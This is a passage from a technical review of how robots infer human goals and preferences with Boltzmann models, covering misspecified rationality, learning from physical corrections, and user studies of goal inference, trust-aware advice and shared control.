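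Their experiments fit the reassuring theorem. In small grids and a spacecraft-landing game, simulated people were overconfident, short-sighted or still learning the controls, and smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended the robot's model from near-optimal play towards a program that imitated these players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. However, the blend moved the model directly towards the players' behaviour, and the unknown reward was a single number. Someone improving a model by hand may fix one bias but leave another that it used to offset, which could make the inferred reward less accurate.

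### What a falling β means

A robot can't compute its own modelling error, because it doesn't know the true choice probabilities. It can notice when nothing on its list explains what the person does. Suppose that the person with the tomatoes can also put them in the fridge, which is worth 0 for both dishes. The robot considers two values of β, 0.2 and 2, and gives each combination of dish and β a probability of 0.25. Then the person puts the tomatoes in the fridge:

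| Hypothesis | Probability of the fridge | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| soup, β = 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| toast, β = 2 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| soup, β = 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.462 |
| toast, β = 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.503 |

The probability of the low β rises from 0.50 to 0.97, while the probability of soup falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. A robot that was certain of β = 2 would assign toast a probability of 0.87 after the same action, because neither goal explains the action well but toast explains it better. The person may want neither, for example because they have decided to order a pizza.

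Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as the robot's confidence in its model rather than a trait of the person. Their robot, a small drone that shares a room with someone walking, keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it at every step. Between updates, it moves the belief back towards equal probabilities, so that older observations count less and confidence can recover after the person behaves unexpectedly.

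To predict the next move, the robot averages over its belief about β. In the tomato example, after the person chooses the fridge, it would give chopping, slicing and the fridge probabilities of 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25. The robot with β fixed at 2 would give slicing a probability of 0.75. In the drone example, flatter probabilities spread the person's predicted position over more places. The drone must find a path with at most a 1 per cent chance of collision, so it keeps further away.

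Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the running estimate with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about, the running estimate kept the drone further from them and got it to its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal the drone didn't know about, the distances were similar, but the drone arrived several seconds sooner with the running estimate. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, so the experiment didn't test how the versions compare when people make room for it.

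Tian and colleagues apply the same idea to drivers who do react. Their robot car guards only against manoeuvres whose probability exceeds a threshold. If β falls in both the leader and follower models, the probabilities even out, and the robot car again guards against nearly every manoeuvre the other car could physically make.

A drone can respond to errors in its human model by keeping its distance, but a robot helping a cook is of little use if it stands back. A robot that is learning preferences can instead learn less from the person's actions. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to physical corrections. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants it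 closer to the table.

Their robot compares the actual push, u_H, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose someone pushes 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, so k = 2. The smallest push that lowers the arm that far is 1 unit straight down, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11. If the sideways push is only 0.2 units, β̂ is 25. A low value suggests that the person was trying to correct something other than the arm's height.

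From β̂ and the change in the features, the robot computes w, the probability that the correction was relevant to what it knows. It then updates the weights in proportion:

θ′ = θ − α · w · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Here, θ contains the cost weights, Φ gives the total features of a path, ξ_R is the planned path, ξ_H is the path after the push, and α is now the step size. This is the usual update when w is 1, but when w is 0 the robot complies with the push without learning from it.

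To learn which values of β̂ to expect, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each correct a moving arm that was holding a cup. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). In a second study, 12 people corrected either a feature the robot could represent or one it couldn't. When the robot couldn't represent the feature, the cautious update left the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one than the usual update did (p = 0.001), and people reported less unintended learning. When it could, there was no significant difference between the updates. A study of 12 people is too small to show that the cautious update has no disadvantage in that case, but the direction of the result is encouraging.

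A low β can mean that the person is clumsy, that the list of rewards lacks the right one, or that the likelihood rests on a wrong assumption about what the person expects the robot to do, and β alone doesn't show which. A high β doesn't prove that the model is good either. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), which extends the approach to demonstrations, warns that a flexible set of rewards can explain almost any single action fairly well. The mismatch then shows up only over many varied actions, when no single reward explains them all. The soup-maker who always slices is an extreme case, because the reward for making toast explains every slice and β stays high.

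### Checks on held-out actions

A designer can catch that kind of error by assigning the goal. For example, the designer can ask people to make soup, fit the model to some of their sessions, and score its predictions on the rest. Comparing that score with the score of a uniform guess is a useful first step, since the Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing in Overcooked. Laidlaw and colleagues used cross-validation for their imitation and piKL builders, which prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the people it was trained on.

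The designer should then look at how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose ten people make soup on ten evenings each and slice 12 times in total. The overall rate fits β = 1 almost perfectly. If the slips are independent, only about one person in 40 should slice four or more times. If one person accounts for ten of the 12 slices, no single β fits all ten people, and the robot needs a model of that person's habit. The designer can make the same comparison between states or times of day.

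The average score can also be misleading, because most actions in a kitchen, such as walking to the counter, are equally likely under every candidate reward, and a model can score well by predicting those. It is better to compute a separate score for the actions whose likelihood differs between candidates, and to check how often the robot recovers the assigned goal. If a richer model improves the predictions but not the recovered goals, there is little reason to spend the extra computation on it.

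### People who are still learning

Early actions can also be misleading because the person may not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before finding that they prefer thrillers. The paper studies what an observer can guarantee about such a person, and the answer depends on how the person learns.

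A learner has *no regret* if the average reward they lose by not taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer of such a learner can do well just by predicting that the person's latest action is the best one. Over T choices, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's own. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better the best action is, because someone who settles on chopping, like a perfect soup-maker, may not reveal the size of the gap.

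The other kind is the Boltzmann learner described earlier, with a fixed β and improving estimates of the rewards. This person keeps slipping, so the observer can learn the size of the gap. The method is to treat the overall frequencies as if they came from a fixed Boltzmann chooser. Suppose that a newcomer with β = 1 wrongly believes for ten evenings that soup needs sliced tomatoes and chops 12 per cent of the time, then learns better and chops 88 per cent of the time. The observer's estimate of how much better chopping is, which should be 2, would typically be:

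| Evenings observed | Estimated advantage of chopping |
|---|---|
| 10 | −2.0 |
| 20 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 |

The early evenings lose their influence slowly. Giving recent evenings more weight would be faster here but would make the estimate noisier. The paper proves its guarantee for this learner in terms of the error in the estimated values, and only conjectures its bounds on how well the observer can match the person's choice probabilities or best action. For a repeated choice, a weaker result about the best action follows directly. An action picked from estimated values can fall short of the best action's value by at most twice the largest error in those estimates, so if the average error shrinks to zero, the average loss does too.

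The guarantees assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while their knowledge improves. A cook who comes to prefer toast after a month of soup would produce a record similar to that of a cook who was learning. A robot that discounted the soup dinners as mistakes would correctly infer what the cook wants tonight but misjudge what the cook used to want.

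## Testing the inference with people

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people, who choose actions according to a model the researcher chose. The true model for a real person is unknown, so a study has to decide what counts as success. Researchers mostly use four measures: how well the robot predicts actions it hasn't seen, how closely the inferred reward matches what the person says they want, how much reward the team earns, and how much the person trusts the robot and how much effort the work takes.

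### Why the measures disagree

A model can make better predictions but worse inferences, as Milli and Dragan's example with two goals showed. The team's reward is also an unreliable measure of inference. If a soup-maker slices the tomatoes by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 1 lowers its belief in soup to 0.14 and makes toast. Once the tomatoes are sliced, toast is worth as much to a soup-maker as purée, so the robot's badly wrong belief doesn't lower the team's score. A robot can also correctly identify soup but lower the score by standing in front of the stove.

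Researchers can check an inferred reward function without relying on the choice model by asking people what they want. But people may not know how much mess they would accept to finish faster until they have had to choose. Many researchers therefore assign the goal, which means they test whether the robot can recover an instruction rather than the person's own preferences.

Trust ratings are hard to interpret. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that people's ratings didn't follow success at the task. Ratings were higher when the robot acknowledged the person's feelings more often, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 on two trust scales. A designer could presumably raise trust this way without improving the inference. Effort is also ambiguous, because a person who stops correcting a robot may be satisfied or may have given up.

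### Goal inference in a shared task

The largest of these studies, *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 196 online participants. Each worked with a virtual robot to visit five or six circles on a screen as quickly as possible. Either partner could complete some circles alone, while others needed both at once. The person clicked on a circle, and their avatar set off towards it. The robot inferred the chosen circle g from the avatar's position h at each step k:

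P(h_{k+1} | g, h_k) ∝ exp(β V_g(h_{k+1}))

V_g(h) = γ^d U − c(γ − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

Here d is the distance from h to g, U is the reward for arriving, and c is the running cost of travelling. Discounting makes a step towards a distant circle less informative. At γ = 0.9, a step towards a circle 20 steps away adds only 15 per cent as much value as a step towards a circle two steps away.

Every participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot kept its original plan unless the plan became unworkable. The reactive robot replanned when the person reached a circle, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still moving. For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's goal directly. For the other half, it inferred the goal with the Boltzmann model and was wrong 27 per cent of the time.

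| Comparison | Time saved per trial | Extra one-person circles completed by the robot | Rise in ratings, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reactive instead of fixed | 0.52 s | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| predictive with inferred goals instead of reactive | 0.47 s | 4.0 | 0.91 |
| predictive with known goals instead of reactive | 0.69 s | 2.3 | 1.44 |

The whole experiment had 39 one-person circles. The robot that had to guess the goal completed more of them than the robot that knew the goal, but its team was slower. The researchers suspect that it sometimes misread the person and went to a different circle. Judging the robots by how much work they did would therefore have favored the one with the slower team.

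Even a fairly unreliable guess was worth acting on. The robot planned as if the person would behave optimally after the current circle. People often don't, but the robot replanned whenever they departed from the plan, so its mistakes didn't last long.

However, the participants chose only the order in which they picked the circles and didn't control how their avatars moved. The software sent each avatar along a curve that first swung to one side, partly so that the inference would make mistakes. The 27 per cent error rate therefore reflects the researchers' choice of curve. The study is good evidence that people benefit from a partner that anticipates them, but it doesn't test whether a Boltzmann model describes how they move.

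### Teaching an arm by pushing it

In two studies by Losey and colleagues, participants pushed a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. The researchers could not observe participants' private preferences, so they chose the correct reward weights themselves and showed participants the path those weights would produce.

In the first study, ten people had to push the arm to correct it when it either tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. One version of the robot updated its weights after each push and replanned the rest of the path. The other gave way when pushed, then returned to its original path. People used less force and spent less time pushing the robot that learned, and it stayed closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for each).

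People's ratings of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of collaboration rose from 1.8 to 4.8. But they found the learning robot no more predictable. One person said it seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push.

The reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated 120 trials as independent, although they came from ten people. The effects on force and time are large enough that they would probably hold up under a stricter analysis. A bigger limitation is that the experiment compared the method only with a robot that learns nothing from the pushes, and almost any sensible way of learning from them might have done better. Losey and colleagues also compared their method with one that bends the path in the direction of the push without changing the reward weights, but only in simulation.

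Their second study tested how much the robot should learn from a single push. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident. An *all-at-once* robot updated every weight after each push, while a *one-at-a-time* robot updated only the weight for the feature that had changed most. Twelve people used both robots, at first knowing which was which. In one task they had to correct only the cup's height, and in the other they had to correct both its height and its angle.

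When both features needed correcting, the one-at-a-time robot's final weights were closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height needed correcting, the weights did not differ significantly overall, and the one-at-a-time robot ended up with a less accurate height. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo.

None of this reduced the force people used or the time they spent pushing. The arm's actual path was no better either, averaged over the two tasks. One likely reason is that the robot was learning while it moved, so it had already covered much of the path by the time its weights were right. A better final reward would matter more when the robot carried the next cup, which the study didn't include.

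### A robot that gives advice

A person who follows a robot's advice may agree with it, or may just trust the robot. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, built this distinction into the likelihood. Their participants guided a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town. At each site, a drone reported the chance that a gunman was inside, and a recommender advised either sending in an armoured robot or entering without it. Deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. The recommender had to infer only the weight w that the person put on health, since the weight on time was 1 − w.

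In their model, the person accepts the advice outright with probability t, their current level of trust. Otherwise they decide for themselves by the Boltzmann rule, which may lead to the recommended action anyway. If q is the Boltzmann probability of that action under a given w, then

P(accept) = t + (1 − t)q

P(refuse) = (1 − t)(1 − q)

Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and q is 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The belief in the reward with q = 0.9 then changes as follows:

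| Trust, t | After acceptance | After refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.125 |

The robot learns less from a person's acceptance when that person trusts it more. A refusal is equally informative at any t below 1, because the factor 1 − t multiplies the probability of refusal under both rewards and cancels. But trusting people seldom refuse. At t = 0.8 they refuse 8 per cent of recommendations on average, and the robot can expect to gain 0.04 bits of information from each recommendation, compared with 0.30 bits at t = 0.

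A robot that left trust out of its model would mistake compliance for agreement. After ten acceptances in a row from someone with t = 0.8, the odds should be 3.7 to 1 in favour of the reward with q = 0.9. A robot that assumed t = 0 would put them at 59,000 to 1. The mistake could also persist, because the robot would keep giving advice to suit that reward and a trusting person would keep taking it.

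Participants reported their trust on a slider after every site. The model predicts that trust will rise when the recommended action turned out at least as well for the person as the alternative, and fall otherwise. This comparison depends on w, so a sudden drop in trust is evidence about w. However, the belief update uses only acceptances and refusals.

### When adapting helped

Bhat and colleagues compared three robots. A *non-learner* assumed the person shared its fixed reward. A *non-adaptive learner* inferred the person's reward and used it to predict their trust and choices, but still gave advice that suited its own reward. An *adaptive learner* gave advice that suited the inferred reward. Each participant completed one mission with each robot.

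Thirty people took part in an experiment where the robot started with an informed prior estimated from earlier participants. Another 24 took part in one where the robot started with a uniform prior over w.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | |
| average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
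| team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior** | | | |
| average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, adapting did not increase trust. People said they would rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.012), perhaps because the adaptive learner's advice was harder to predict. With the uniform prior, people trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than either of the others and reported less frustration. Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

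The large gap in trust partly reflects how badly the other two robots started. In an earlier 12-person version of the study, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), the uniform prior also set the non-adapting robots' own weights. If the 24-person experiment did the same, those robots valued health and time equally, whereas people in this task tend to care more about health. The adaptive learner would then have been compared with robots that kept giving advice most participants thought reckless. In the other experiment, a non-learner with good average weights earned a trust of 0.73, so a designer whose users are similar may gain more from good average weights than from learning each person's reward.

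Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the extra trust didn't improve performance because the drone's report usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves. Participants therefore made much the same choices whatever the robot advised. The adaptive learner's recommendations matched those choices more often, which may be why people trusted it more. A robot that predicted people's habitual choices and recommended them would presumably have earned similar trust without estimating their reward functions.

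The performance score combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by preferences that participants had stated before the mission. Bhat and colleagues don't report a comparison of the inferred w with those stated preferences, which would have directly tested the inference.

In the 2024 paper's simulations, a mismatched reward reduced trust mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, even a robot with the wrong weights kept the simulated person's trust. Matching weights didn't guarantee trust. If both partners were extremely cautious and threats were rare, the robot kept recommending protection that proved unnecessary, and the person, who judged it by outcomes, trusted it less.

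### Shared control of a robot arm

In *shared control*, a person steers a robot with a joystick or similar device while the robot adds its own movements towards the goal it has inferred. A correct guess doesn't help much if the person can't tell that the robot has made it, because they will keep steering.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, address this with a Boltzmann model of the user. Their reward for a joystick movement is the progress it makes towards a goal minus a penalty for effort. The robot uses this model to infer the goal, then uses it again to choose movements that reveal its guess. Writing θ* for the goal the robot thinks most likely, it scores the clarity of its own action a_R as

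log P(a_R | s; θ*) − log max over θ ≠ θ* of P(a_R | s; θ)

The score is high if someone heading for θ* would be much more likely to make this movement than someone heading for any other goal. The robot adds a multiple of this score to the usual value of approaching the goal, so it may take a less direct path to make its guess obvious.

In a simulation with two objects close together, 20 participants paused halfway and said which object the robot had inferred they wanted. They were right 54 per cent of the time with ordinary assistance, which is little better than guessing, and 96 per cent of the time with moderately clear movements. Making the movements even clearer raised this to 99 per cent, but some people found the robot too assertive.

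Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Clearer movements reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent but increased the time taken by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Ratings of collaboration rose from 5.3 to 8.2 out of 10. Liu and colleagues argue that people with motor impairments would often accept the delay to save effort. That seems plausible, though they don't report recruiting any for the study.

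Both versions of the arm used the same inference, so the improvement came from showing the guess. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they acknowledge that clear, forceful movements towards the wrong object could be harder to resist.

Two boxes are a small list of goals. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, have a language model propose goals as the work goes on, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate. The robot then updates its belief over them with

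P(a_H | s; θ) ∝ exp(β [cos(a_H, a_R) + 1])

where cos(a_H, a_R) is the cosine of the angle between the person's joystick movement and the movement the robot would make for that goal. This avoids one of the problems with continuous actions. If the person can move equally easily in every direction, the normaliser is the same for every goal and the robot can ignore it. When the person's movement points away from the robot's proposed movement for every goal, the robot stops helping. This gives it a simple way to respond when the right goal isn't on the list.

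Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. Compared with controlling the arm without help, they succeeded about as often and took about as long overall, but spent less of that time at the controls. Eleven of the 12 preferred the system to the alternatives.

These benefits don't depend on the Boltzmann form. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) used Gaussian likelihoods for the person's gaze and joystick commands to infer which of six possible goals they had. Its 20 participants retrieved objects at least 61 per cent faster, and with at least 60 per cent less joystick input, than with either of two earlier methods of sharing control.

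The list of goals may matter more than the shape of the likelihood. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, scored goals by distance and by agreement with the joystick, without a Boltzmann model. In their study with 18 people, assistance that worked well with a correct list of goals hindered and frustrated users when the list was wrong or incomplete. Estimating how rational the user is during the task has so far been tried only on simulated people. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) does this with a model of limited reasoning other than the Boltzmann model.

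### What remains untested

Most of these studies are small, as was the pilot by Malik and colleagues. If 12 people each try two robots, the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. With 24 people, the minimum is about 0.6 times. Bhat and colleagues describe team performance as unchanged under the uniform prior, but the adaptive learner averaged 5.7 points more than the non-learner. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real improvement. Many of the participants were students or other young adults, who may be quicker than most people to work out what a robot is doing.

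The rewards in these studies were simple. The robot in Bhat and colleagues' study had one weight to learn, the robot in Losey and colleagues' study had one or two, and the robot arm in Liu and colleagues' study had two possible goals to consider. With so few candidates, a robot seldom sees a choice that several quite different rewards explain equally well, though such choices are normal in a kitchen. Losey and colleagues also chose features that people could easily understand, such as height above the table, and gave the robot every feature it needed.

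In most of the tasks, the experimenter set the goal, and participants did not have to eat the dinner or otherwise live with the result. A person who really dislikes what the robot is doing may push harder, refuse sooner or stop using it. The experiments were also too short to show whether people form habits around the robot or start to exploit its mistakes.

The experiments also provide little evidence about which likelihood to use, because they compared learning with not learning, or clear movements with ambiguous ones, and usually changed several parts of the robot at once. A more informative experiment would keep the planner, the prior and the list of rewards the same and change only the likelihood, for instance by replacing one that assumes the cook works alone with the best-response version. It should include meals where the two versions lead the robot to act differently, since otherwise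 neither the team's reward nor the person's effort could show which is better.
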